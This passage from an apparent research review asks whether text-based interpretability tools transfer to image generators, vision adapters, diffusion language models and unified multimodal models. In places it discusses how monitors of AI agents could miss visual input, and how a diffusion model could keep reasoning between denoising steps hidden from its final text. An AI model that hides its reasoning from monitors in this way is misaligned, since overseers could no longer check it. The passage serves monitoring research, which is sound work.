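Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors needed the fewest changes. Researchers could train and apply them much as they do in language models, but they had to handle the run without a prompt and choose the right denoising steps. Some sparse autoencoders worked on a second model without retraining, although in both cases one model was a faster version of the other.

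Circuit tracing needed more redesign, including transcoders that account for the noise level and a way to follow links between text and image, but its central idea of replacing some layers and freezing the rest stayed the same. Labelling features also required new methods, because researchers can't label an image feature by reading the text on which it is active.

The logit lens can't be applied directly to image generators, because they have no vocabulary of output words to compare with their hidden states. The nearest substitute is the model's current estimate of the finished picture. At the first step this estimate showed nothing, even though Tinaz and colleagues could already find the picture's layout in the hidden states.

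These results give some reason to hope that interpretability methods will still work when architectures change. Sparse autoencoders kept working when image generators moved from U-Nets to transformers, and much of the new work went into handling repeated passes through the same weights. Language models that generate text by diffusion and future systems that reason in vectors over many steps may pose a similar problem.

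But the ease of adapting these methods also supports the case for waiting. Three researchers adapted circuit tracing to FLUX the year after it was published for language models. If adapting a method is that quick, alignment researchers can develop it on language models and apply it to an image model once one becomes dangerous. The methods' weaknesses carried over too. Simple steering vectors remained hard to outperform, much as Google DeepMind's team had found with simple methods on language models. And every intervention here concerned something visible in the picture, such as a colour, an object or a style. Finding something a model is hiding is a harder test, and success with stop signs is weak evidence that the same methods would pass it.

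## Whether methods made for text can read what a vision adapter passes on

Vision adapters raise a narrower question than image generators, because their output goes into a language model, which researchers already have tools to interpret. Adapters need little study of their own if those tools work as well on images as on text, but otherwise a monitor built with the tools may miss what an agent saw.

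Researchers call the vectors that an adapter produces image tokens.

### Features learned from text

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues looked for the layers at which image tokens begin to resemble text. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B, a small language model with 26 layers, and trained only a single matrix between the two. Because the language model's weights never changed, they could reuse sparse autoencoders that others had trained on its hidden states for text.

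At each layer, they measured how badly the autoencoder reconstructed the image tokens and what share of its features was active. To test whether the features meant anything, they had GPT-4o read the existing descriptions of the three most active features and judge whether any strongly matched something in the picture.

All three measures converged around layer 18. In earlier layers, the autoencoder used many features, reconstructed the tokens poorly and seldom produced a matching description. This suggests that a tool trained on text can interpret very little image information in the first two thirds of the network.

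The pattern depended on the language model. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same late match in two Gemma models but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the autoencoders reconstructed image tokens badly at every layer and their descriptions rarely fitted the picture.

In these experiments the language model had never trained on images. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tried features learned from text on a version of LLaVA whose language model had trained on images, and described the results on LessWrong as work in progress. They used 100 small pictures from each of 100 categories. In layer 10, a feature for underwater animals and marine research was among the strongest for 88 of the 100 dolphin pictures. A simple classifier given only the features did nearly as well at identifying the categories as the vision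 encoder itself.

The labels were less reliable than the classifier. For 89 of 100 pictures of clouds, a leading feature in layer 12 was labelled as being about cloud computing. The feature evidently responds to something about clouds, but someone who read only the label would think the picture showed a data centre. A classifier can learn to use such a feature correctly, but a monitor that relies on the labels would misidentify the picture.

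### Comparing images with the right text

The late match could mean that image tokens have little readable content in early layers, or that the tools compare them with the wrong text. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives strong evidence for the second explanation.

Older lenses compare a hidden state with a fixed list of vocabulary items, which are output words for the logit lens and input words for a similar method. Neither list changes from layer to layer, and neither contains words in context. Krojer and colleagues instead ran about three million picture captions through the language model and stored the hidden states of their words at eight different layers. For an image token with hidden state h, they then looked for the stored vectors r with the highest cosine similarity,

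cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

and returned the words and captions these came from. One patch of a tall building matched the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. The input vector for "stories" alone couldn't distinguish floors from tales.

The LatentLens paper tested 15 vision-language models. Nine were built for the study by pairing each of three language models with each of three encoders and training only the adapter, and six were existing models. For each method, GPT-5 saw an image patch and the five best-matching words, and counted the image token as readable if at least one word was related to the image. Averaged over models and layers, 68% of image tokens were judged readable with LatentLens, 32% with the input vocabulary and 24% with the logit lens.

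This standard is generous, because a word also counted if it described something elsewhere in the picture. A patch of lawn labelled "dog" could pass if there was a dog in another part of the image. But the same standard applied to all three methods, and the judge agreed substantially with people on 1,020 examples, so the older lenses clearly made image tokens look less readable than they are.

The stored vectors also showed where the older comparisons went wrong. Image tokens that had just entered the language model tended to resemble words from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. This probably explains much of what Venhoff and colleagues found. Their layer 3 autoencoder was trained on text at layer 3, so it would work poorly on an image token that resembled text at layer 8, even if the token's content was clear. The same mismatch may also explain the failure on LLaMA-3.1, since Krojer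 and colleagues found readable image tokens throughout their closely related Llama 3 models. But the two groups trained their adapters differently, so the comparison isn't exact.

LatentLens needed adjusting too. It initially read only about a third of the image tokens in two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the worst drops to a few stored vectors that were the nearest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. After they rescaled each coordinate, separately for images and text, about 50% to 80% of tokens were readable at every layer, so the first result had understated how much could be read in those models.

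The example most relevant to agents that read screens is a picture of written words. In one of the nine combinations, LatentLens returned the words in the picture, including "couch". The logit lens, which predicts what comes next, returned likely continuations such as "potato". With an encoder trained without text, LatentLens returned only generic words such as "screenshot".

### A much larger language model

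Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with GLM-5.2, which has 78 layers. They used a Jacobian lens, which measures how much a small change to a hidden state would raise the final score of a given word. For each layer and word, they calculated

v = average of ∂(final score of the word) / ∂h

over 23 images, and then scored a hidden state as v · h. This takes into account, approximately, what the remaining layers will do to the hidden state, which the logit lens ignores.

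In a picture of a dog on grass, the Jacobian lens favoured "dog" on the dog's patches by layer 12. In a stricter test with "dog" and "cat", the logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50. A probe on the projector's output could separate patches of the object from background almost perfectly, and the language model's layers improved this separation very little. The projector had therefore passed on usable content from the start.

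The researchers compared each image token with every word in GLM's input vocabulary, and the closest match was hardly closer than a random vector's would be. The average image token was nearly perpendicular to the average text token at the input, with a cosine similarity of 0.02, but the similarity rose to 0.91 by the last layer.

The Jacobian lens was tested on an easier task than LatentLens, because it was only used to choose between two words that the researchers supplied. Someone monitoring an agent usually doesn't know which two words to compare. The lens also worked poorly on the smaller Qwen3 models that Lee and colleagues fitted with the same kind of projector. Those models answered the questions about the pictures correctly, so correct answers don't guarantee that a particular tool can read a model.

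### Whether the model uses what the tools read

Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the language model uses the content their method reads. Other researchers have looked for this kind of use by steering image tokens.

In pictures of dogs, Lee and colleagues added the Jacobian direction for "cat" to the dog's image tokens at a dose of 0.2. In at least 22 of 24 trials, "cat" overtook "dog" in the model's scores, and the written answers changed to match. The model still gave the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 trials. Random directions, the logit lens's direction for "cat" and the average difference between cat and dog pictures each worked at most once in 24 trials. Adding the Jacobian direction to the question's words never worked, so the edit seems to have changed what the model took the picture to show.

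On the smaller Qwen3 models, the same procedure changed at most one answer in 12.

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a different pattern in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, whose developers had trained its language model on images. The average difference between two classes of picture steered the model's answers well. When a picture of hay bales on a farm was steered towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. But directions taken from text, whether from the output vocabulary or the hidden states of the class names, did no better than random ones.

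Rajaram and colleagues suggest that this is because image features become more like text features in deeper layers, by which point the model has stopped using the image tokens. Steering was weaker in later layers, and setting all image tokens to zero after layer 12 hardly affected how coherent the descriptions were. Coherence is a weak test, since a fluent description can be wrong. If the explanation is right, though, a monitor that can read image tokens only once they resemble text will read them after the model has stopped using them.

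The group also trained sparse autoencoders on LLaVA-NeXT's hidden states for both pictures and text. About 20 of the features were enough to reproduce most of a steering vector's effect. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained a larger autoencoder on an 8-billion-parameter version and had a 72-billion-parameter model describe the features from example pictures. People judged 75% of the sampled descriptions correct. When the researchers held a feature for happiness at a high value, a model that had said it had no feelings answered "happiness". But they edited the text tokens as well as the image tokens at the 25th layer, so the result doesn't show that the model was still using the image tokens there.

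Kravets and colleagues took a more direct route and trained the adapter to suit the text tools. They added a second term to its training loss:

loss = error on the answer + ‖h − SAE(h)‖²

Here h is the hidden state of an image token and SAE(h) is its reconstruction by an autoencoder trained on text, averaged over several layers. The adapter then has to produce image tokens that text features can represent. With the DINOv2 encoder and Gemma-2-2B, the features matched the picture about three times as often, and the matches began in the first layer.

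To test control, the researchers removed or replaced one object in each of 100 pictures by editing its image tokens with text features. An edit scored 2 if it worked without adding invented details, 1 if it worked but added some, and 0 if it failed.

| Adapter | Remove an object | Replace an object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Trained to suit the text features | 1.43 | 1.46 |

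The low scores in the first row agree with Rajaram and colleagues' findings. In an ordinary vision-language model, directions learned from text may describe an image token without controlling it. The second row suggests that developers could avoid this problem when they build the adapter. The extra training slightly reduced the smallest model's scores on most benchmarks but improved most of LLaMA's scores.

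However, training an adapter this way pushes it to express everything in terms the dictionary already contains. Kravets and colleagues acknowledge that a rare visual concept may activate a broader, less precise feature. The resulting image tokens could be easy to read but leave out what made the picture unusual.

The choice of encoder also affects how reliably features show where an object is. The token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay on that object 93% of the time with DINOv2, but 20% of the time with CLIP, which is far more commonly used. A text tool could correctly report that a "delete" button is on the screen and still point to the wrong place.

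### Different components for the same task

Researchers who trace circuits need to know which parts of the network perform a task, and these can differ between pictures and text. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models five tasks, each in a text version and a picture version. In one task, the model counted the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. For each version, the researchers looked for the smallest set of neurons and attention heads that preserved over 80% of the model's performance.

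On average, the sets for text and pictures shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was low even in Gemma 3, whose language model had trained on images from the beginning. The researchers then divided each circuit into three parts, which process the list or picture, process the question, and produce the answer, and swapped these parts between the text and picture versions.

The parts that handle the question and answer were interchangeable between the text and picture circuits, even though they consisted largely of different components. Swapping the parts that process the list or picture reduced performance to the level of random components. So a circuit diagram drawn from text would be wrong about how the model takes in a picture, but fairly accurate about how it then handles the question and answer.

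The models were also worse at the picture versions. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that image tokens come to resemble text too late, after later positions have already used them. They copied the hidden states of image tokens from late layers back into early ones and ran the model again. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap between pictures and text. They chose the layers that worked best, which somewhat inflates the gain, but the same change usually helped less on text.

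Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, also argue that models use visual information late, mainly from experiments on PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers. Its image tokens changed little from layer to layer. Overwriting them in the last three layers with copies from layers 2 to 4 barely changed the model's output, but doing the same to text tokens ruined it. Attention to image tokens was low until near the last layer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model processes the text first and uses the image afterwards.

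The overwriting experiment is inconclusive because it would give the same result if the model had finished using the image tokens before the last three layers, as Rajaram and colleagues believe of LLaVA-NeXT. The attention figures are averages per token, and a picture supplies many more tokens than a short question, so total attention to the picture can still be high when each token receives little. Suppressing the 20 attention heads that attended most to the picture lowered the share of accurate captions from 83% to 66% but left accuracy on questions at 68%. Shanbhag and colleagues used only 100 to 200 examples for most tests and caution that larger models may behave differently.

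Despite their differences, these experiments all show that image tokens and text tokens reach similar stages of processing at different layers. A tool that works best at layer 15 on text may work best at another layer on images, and the right layer probably varies between models.

### Results from joint embedding spaces

Some evidence that seems to count against text tools concerns a different kind of network. CLIP and similar models place whole pictures and whole captions in a shared embedding space, where matching pairs lie close together. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a concept such as "sky" has the same direction in that space for pictures as for captions.

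Researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on picture vectors and another on caption vectors, then paired features that stood for the same thing. For 65 kinds of everyday object, the average cosine distance between the paired features' directions was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 60 degrees. Identical directions would have a distance of 0 and perpendicular ones a distance of 1. Some of the difference could come from training the two autoencoders separately, but pairs trained on the same kind of data differed less.

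This is a problem for anyone who labels picture features by comparing them with CLIP's text vectors, as several groups studying image generators and vision encoders do. It is much less relevant to vision-language models. In LLaVA, the patch vectors come from CLIP's image encoder and pass through an adapter, while the user's words never go through CLIP's text encoder. The adapter can rotate the picture's directions in any way that helps the language model. The steering experiments are better evidence on whether those directions then line up with the language model's own.

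### What the adapter leaves out

Every tool discussed so far examines what reached the language model. None can reveal what the encoder detected but the adapter lost.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured this loss in two ways. They first compared each picture's nearest neighbours, among thousands of others, before and after the adapter. Only about half the neighbours stayed the same in LLaVA and Idefics2, and only about a tenth did in Qwen2.5-VL. Yet Qwen's vectors were much more useful for finding birds of the same species after the adapter, so an adapter can rearrange information without losing it. The other two models' vectors became less useful for this task.

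Their second measure is more useful for explaining mistakes. They trained another network to reconstruct each patch's original vector from the adapter's output, and mapped where it failed. In one example, LLaVA was asked for the fifth number in a photograph and wrongly answered "18". Several of the patches containing the answer were among the worst reconstructed. A failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is lost, but poorly reconstructed patches were generally a good predictor of wrong answers.

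In experiments with GLM-5.2, Lee and colleagues showed both how much a small projector can pass on and how much it can miss. They gave the model multiple-choice tests with and without the pictures. MMMU and its harder version, MMMU-Pro, contain exam questions with images, and BLINK tests basic perception, such as judging which of two points is nearer.

| Test | Random guessing | Without images | With images |
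|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |

A gain of 14.5 points on MMMU-Pro is impressive for such a small projector, but the language model accounted for much of the performance, since it scored 42.3% without any visual input. In the Qwen3 family, with the same kind of projector, scores on this test rose from 31.9% to 45.3% as the language model grew from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters. This supports the claim that the language model does the reasoning.

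The projector was trained only on single images and did badly on questions that involved several. In 44.5% of its responses to those questions, the model gave no usable answer. Results were mixed even with one image, which raised scores by 24.4 points on questions about how objects are arranged but lowered them by 14.1 points on questions about which surface is lighter.

Lee and colleagues then trained the projector further on 1,000 examples of a single skill. The model's accuracy rose from 26.2% to 56.4% at finding matching points in two pictures merged into one image, and from 57.8% to 84.4% at judging which pictures are most similar. Since the encoder and the language model stayed frozen, the projector must have started to pass on something it had dropped or garbled before. Someone who studied only the language model before that training would have found nothing in it to repair.

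### What a text-only programme would catch and miss

Tools developed entirely on text would still catch much of what matters in an agent that sees. They would cover what the model does after taking in an image, which is where scheming would most likely occur. The question and answer parts are interchangeable, which suggests that a probe at the end of a prompt has a fair chance of working whether the evidence came from a document or a screenshot. The tools could also identify common objects, and probably written words, if they compared image tokens with text from the right layers.

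A feature dictionary made for text would miss anything the vision adapter failed to pass on to the language model. If an agent misread the date on an invoice, the language model might contain only the wrong date, and researchers would have to compare the encoder's output with the adapter's to find out why. The dictionary would also be weak on visual details it has no feature for, and on where things are in the image.

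Methods made for text have a more serious gap when images are deliberately misleading. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a defence that uses separate safety directions for text and images. Without the image directions, one kind of attack using altered images succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL 46.1% of the time, compared with 4.6% when they were included.

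These gaps are a good reason to test every text tool on images before anyone relies on it to monitor an agent, and to do some work on adapters themselves. Building a second set of methods from scratch isn't justified, because most of the failures inside the language model went away when researchers changed the layer, the reference text or the adapter's training. Premise 3 of the low-priority case is therefore fairly accurate about where the reasoning happens, but it doesn't follow that researchers can study that reasoning through text alone. The most important experiments also haven't been done. These groups tested their methods on subjects such as dogs, bananas and couches, and none of them checked whether a probe for deception still works when the model reads the same conversation from a screenshot.

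## Whether findings on image models have helped explain language models

Over two years ago, the commenter who recommended studying image models predicted that researchers would return to language models with better methods. There is a precedent for this from the years when interpretability researchers mostly studied vision.

### The precedent

Around 2020, researchers led by Chris Olah at OpenAI published a series of articles about InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind summarised the series' three main claims in his Alignment Newsletter: people can understand a network's features, they can understand the weights that connect features into circuits, and different networks learn similar features. Shah thought the last claim was the most speculative.

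The best evidence for the second claim came from ten neurons that detect curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced how earlier layers combine simple stripe detectors into detectors for lines and short curves, and how the ten neurons combine these to detect longer curves. Each neuron is roughly a rotated copy of the others, so an explanation of one covers the rest. Shah estimated that such symmetries reduce the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

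To test their explanation, one of the researchers wrote weights by hand without looking at the original ones. The team then showed artificial curves to both sets of neurons. The handmade neurons responded in about the same way as the originals across a range of sizes and orientations. But according to Shah, they couldn't handle different colours and textures, while the originals could. The researchers had understood the core of the circuit, but not everything it did.

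This work had a lasting influence on language research, beyond the encouragement that Nanda described in *200 COP in MI*. Barez and colleagues credit the series with treating networks as understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. Researchers later applied this approach to language models and found induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier in a text and "Mary" appears again, an induction head helps to predict "Smith". *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still cites the 2020 work when defining a circuit.

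The precedent is weaker support for studying image *generators*, because InceptionV1 is a classifier. Researchers may have studied vision first partly because image classifiers were the most impressive networks at the time. The rotated copies also made the curve circuit unusually easy to explain. Shah wondered whether language has any equivalent or whether this kind of symmetry is specific to vision.

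### Which way methods have travelled since 2023

Since then, methods have mostly moved from language models to image models. Researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023, had scaled them to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, and then tried them on image generators. Circuit tracing with transcoders made the same move a year or two later, as did steering vectors built from contrasting pairs of prompts. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders to re-examine InceptionV1, and found curve detectors that the original team had missed.

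The history is a little less one-sided if it includes the mathematics behind sparse autoencoders, which comes from decades of work on sparse coding. A famous early study of sparse coding, from 1996, used photographs of natural scenes, but it predates modern image generators.

Barez and colleagues discuss at some length whether interpretability methods carry over between kinds of network. Their examples of success are methods that people adapted from ordinary language models to other designs, including vision-language models. They name no finding on an image generator that changed how anyone studies language models, and neither do the two 2026 studies of diffusion language models described below. No clear example from 2025 or 2026 has turned up elsewhere either. Ideas can spread without a citation, but there should be at least one such example if image generators were already an important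 source of lessons for language models.

### Language models that denoise

Diffusion language models are the most obvious place to apply findings on image generators to language models, because they produce text in much the same way as an image generator produces a picture. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it writes one token at a time and can't change a token later. A diffusion language model works on many positions at once and improves them over repeated passes.

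In the most common version, noise takes the form of blanks. Training hides a random fraction t of the tokens in a passage, and the model has to restore them. Its loss is

L = average of (1/t) × sum over the blanks of −log p(correct token)

The factor 1/t compensates for passages with few blanks. To generate text, the model starts with only blanks and predicts all of them. The sampler keeps some of the predictions, usually the most confident, blanks out the rest and runs the model again. For "The cat sat on the mat", it might fix "The" and "on" first and "cat" several passes later.

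Google's DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of blanks. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes how Google retrained an ordinary model, Gemma 4, to refine 256 tokens at a time. The new model settles about 20 tokens per pass and writes roughly 1,500 tokens a second on one H100 chip. Speed is its main attraction. When Google released the model in June 2026, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) advertised text generation up to four times faster.

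Diffusion language models are still unusual. Thakoor calls DiffusionGemma experimental, and other researchers at Google DeepMind wrote in June that most frontier systems were autoregressive. It is unclear how many people use diffusion language models. They matter here mainly because they might become more common, and because findings about image diffusion could apply to them.

### Sparse features in diffusion language models

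Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, built the first set of sparse autoencoders for such models. They studied Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, which both fill in blanks, and compared them with two autoregressive models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. For each model they trained 36 autoencoders with about 16,000 features each, covering six layers and six levels of sparsity, on 150 million tokens of text.

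The researchers had to change the usual method in two ways to work with diffusion. They trained one set of autoencoders on the blank positions and another on the visible tokens, and they steered at every denoising step, either at all positions or only at those still blank.

Wang and colleagues first replaced a layer's hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model predicted the missing words. This usually makes an ordinary language model's predictions worse, but in the early layers of both diffusion models, a reconstruction from only a few features improved them. They treat this as evidence for the method. However, a perfect reconstruction would leave the predictions unchanged, so an improvement also means that the autoencoder has altered the computation it is supposed to describe.

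For steering, they gave the models neutral openings such as "Once upon a time," and strengthened one feature while the model wrote 30 tokens. The diffusion models took 30 steps to do so. The score was

S = C + 0.3 × P

where C is how much more strongly the feature's concept appeared in the text, and P is the relative fall in perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model. P is negative if steering makes the text less fluent. In Dream's last tested layer, for example, C was 0.33 and P was 0.18, which gives 0.38.

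| Layer | Qwen | Dream, trained on blanks | Dream, trained on visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream did better at every layer except 14, but in the first three rows this was mostly because steering damaged its fluency less. At layer 5, the concept came through slightly more strongly in Qwen. The big difference was at layer 27, where C was 0.03 for Qwen and about 0.3 for Dream. Repeated intervention may explain this, but the comparison can't establish it because the two models also had different weights and separately trained features.

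Wang and colleagues then compared three orders in which Dream can fill in its blanks. On 800 school maths questions, it got 8% right when it filled in the blanks at random, and 56% and 59% with the two orders that started with the blanks it was surest about. With those two orders, the features at blank positions changed a lot early on and then settled. With the random order, they changed less throughout. This suggests that the changes in features may be related to accuracy, but three orders are too few to show that they are.

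Autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on the version trained to follow instructions, except at layer 27. Researchers may therefore not have to train new autoencoders each time a developer fine-tunes a model.

### What they borrowed from image diffusion

Findings on image models have done very little to help explain language models. Wang and colleagues cite Surkov and colleagues' work on SDXL Turbo as evidence that diffusion models aren't inherently uninterpretable. That is some encouragement, but their method comes from language models, and they worked out the changes to it themselves.

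Wang and colleagues also did not use a finding from image models that might have helped. Mazur and colleagues' transcoders for FLUX's text tokens had worked much better when they received the noise level as an input. Wang and colleagues trained each autoencoder on passages that ranged from having a few blanks to being almost entirely blank, but did not give it the fraction of blanks as an input. Adding that input would be an easy experiment, and if it improved the features, it would be a real but modest example of image-model research helping language-model research.

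The second study is closer to the concerns of alignment researchers. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, asked whether people can still monitor a model's reasoning when part of it happens between denoising steps. Besides its draft text, DiffusionGemma passes a vector for each position from one step to the next. If it gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%, that vector is

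0.7 × (vector for "cat") + 0.3 × (vector for "dog")

before further processing. If nobody can read these vectors, the longest chain of computation between readable points is up to 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4, which leaves a lot of room for hidden reasoning. If people can read them, it is only 1.1 times as long.

The researchers therefore limited each vector to the few tokens with a probability above 3%. With this limit, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests. Even at the first steps, over 85% of these tokens matched or resembled words that ended up at or near the same position, so the vectors mostly hold guesses about the final text. Monitors that read only the final text did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4.

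One exception was a task in which the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it. Someone who saw only the final text would miss a step that the answer depended on.

Some of these findings resemble what researchers have seen in image generators. Tinaz and colleagues could predict a picture's rough layout from the first pass. When someone asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted after one step that nothing would follow position 55, and its answer came to 50 tokens. But Engels and colleagues don't draw on any interpretability research on image diffusion. They found this by reading the model's predicted tokens, and their main tool was the logit lens, which doesn't work directly on image generators. They list as an open question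 whether parts of the model specialise in early or late steps, and compare this with the layers of ordinary language models, although researchers already have good evidence that early and late steps do different things in image generators.

### A warning from tables of data

A finding from images may not hold when someone applies it to another kind of data. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* tested this on variational autoencoders that compressed each input into ten numbers. The researchers trained five versions on each of four tables of data, such as census records and wine measurements, and on dSprites, a set of simple artificial shapes. They did 75 training runs, with three random starts for each combination. They then applied a set of interventions that two of them had developed on images.

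The clearest failure involved β-VAE, a version that compresses more aggressively in the hope that each number will stand for one property. On the shapes, varying each of its ten numbers changed the output 79% as much as in a standard autoencoder. On the census records, it changed the output only about 0.4% as much. Someone who had chosen β-VAE because of its image results would have ended up with a nearly useless model for the census records.

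The other main result is less convincing. The researchers scored how selectively each number responds to one group of inputs, such as those about education, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.125 for shapes and 0.092 for tables. But when they assigned inputs to groups at random, the score across all runs fell only from 0.099 to 0.080, so most of the score doesn't reflect meaningful groups.

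One of the methods failed outright, but it failed on images too, because of the networks' design rather than the data. The method freezes a layer and measures how much of an effect disappears. In these networks every signal passes through every layer, so freezing any layer blocks nearly everything, and the method can't distinguish between layers.

The study used only one artificial image set and one setting for β-VAE, and its non-image data was tables rather than language. It is still a useful warning, since moving from Stable Diffusion to a language model usually changes both the data and the network's design.

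### How the prediction stands

The commenter's prediction depended on someone coming close to fully understanding an image model. No one has done so with an image generator, so the prediction remains untested. It still deserves little weight in deciding what to work on now, because the lessons that clearly carried over to language models came from classifiers several years ago. Researchers studying diffusion language models have borrowed little from work on image diffusion, though they had every reason to.

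Diffusion language models may weaken the case for studying image generators to understand language models. Before any were available, a researcher worried about future models that reason over many denoising steps could reasonably practise on Stable Diffusion. Now anyone can download DiffusionGemma, which reasons in text, has an autoregressive counterpart for comparison and can attempt the tasks that alignment researchers care about. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes mechanistic work on models that fill in blanks as still emerging, so much remains to be studied in these models directly.

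Image research could still prove useful if these models become harder to read. Engels and colleagues warn that their reassuring results may depend on how Google trained DiffusionGemma, and would like someone to train a version that reasons strategically between steps and hides that reasoning from its final answer. The logit lens might miss such reasoning. Yeung and colleagues designed their dictionary for Stable Diffusion to show when each feature acts during a run, which an investigator would want to know. If a similar tool detected the hidden reasoning and the logit lens didn't, the commenter would finally have a good example of image research helping to explain language models.

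## Whether models that write and draw use one set of concepts

A unified multimodal model can write an answer, interpret a photograph and draw a picture, so the network that makes the picture may also be the one that reasons about the request. Suppose a model has one internal direction for "happy" and uses it both to write a cheerful sentence and to draw a smile. A researcher who learned to control that direction in text could then control the pictures too. If the two tasks use unrelated directions, the model is more like a language model and an image generator that share a network.

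Developers use the word "unified" loosely, and some of these models share much more than others.

### Three designs

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a red cube. In the most unified design, the weights that process the word "red" also draw the red surface. Emu3.5, a model with 34 billion parameters, does this by treating a picture as a kind of text. It has a fixed list of codes for small pieces of image, much as a vocabulary is a list of words. The transformer processes the prompt and predicts the code for the first piece of the picture. The sampler adds a code to the sequence, the transformer predicts the next one, and this continues until the grid is full. A decoder then turns the codes into pixels. When Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, ran Emu3.5, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels took 32 × 32 codes, so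 the model made 1,024 predictions and each covered 16 × 16 pixels. The model gives a whole sequence the probability

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

where any x can be a piece of a word or a piece of the cube.

*Pseudo-Unification* (Yang, Kong and Rao, 2026) describes two other models with a single transformer. Janus-Pro also predicts image codes, while Show-o2 makes pictures by flow matching, the straight-path form of denoising that FLUX uses. In Show-o2, the words "red cube" and the noisy picture pass through the same transformer at every denoising step.

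BAGEL can write as well as draw, unlike Stable Diffusion 3, which only draws. It has one set of weights for writing and another for drawing, and attention joins the two much as it joins text and image in Stable Diffusion 3. When BAGEL draws a red cube, the tokens for "red cube" go through the writing weights and the tokens for the half-finished picture go through the drawing weights. At each layer, attention lets the picture tokens use information from the word "red".

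OmniGen2 consists of two networks. A vision-language model processes the request and outputs a sequence of vectors, which guide a separate diffusion transformer as it turns noise into an image of a red cube. This is close to how Qwen-Image works, and OmniGen2 could fairly be called a language model with an image generator attached.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

Outsiders know much less about GPT-4o, the best-known system of this kind. OpenAI added image generation to it in March 2025. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the new generator as autoregressive, whereas DALL·E was a diffusion model, and as embedded "natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. This seems to rule out a language model that merely instructs a separate diffusion model. The addendum doesn't reveal how many weights writing and drawing share, or what produces the final pixels.

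OpenAI's announcement, titled *Jetzt neu* in its German version, includes a picture of a whiteboard with a diagram that runs from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion model to pixels. The words in the diagram came from the prompt for that sample picture, so they aren't a disclosure of how GPT-4o makes images. The newsletter Interconnects gave a similar arrangement as the best outside guess, in which GPT-4o first makes a rough picture piece by piece and a diffusion model then refines it.

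OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a thinking mode that lets the system reason, use tools and search the live web before it draws. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, names two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. The names don't show whether these models share weights with the ones that write ChatGPT's answers. Zeng and colleagues also count Google's Gemini among the systems that generate images natively. Neither company publishes these models' weights, so outside researchers have to study open models.

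### Pseudo-unification

Yang and colleagues started from a task in which BAGEL had to work out that the answer was the American flag. The model gave the right answer in text but failed to draw the flag. Harmon, a model about a tenth of BAGEL's size, drew a cruder picture but got the flag right. The researchers call BAGEL's kind of failure pseudo-unification, and they looked for its causes inside ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

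They used a form of entropy that describes how varied a set of vectors is. For each pair of vectors in a prompt, they computed a similarity

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets how far apart two vectors must be to count as distant. Dividing the whole table K by the sum of its diagonal gives A, and the entropy is

H = log(tr(Aᵅ)) / (1 − α), with α = 1.01

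where tr means the sum of the diagonal. If all n vectors are identical, H is 0. If they are all far apart, H is log n.

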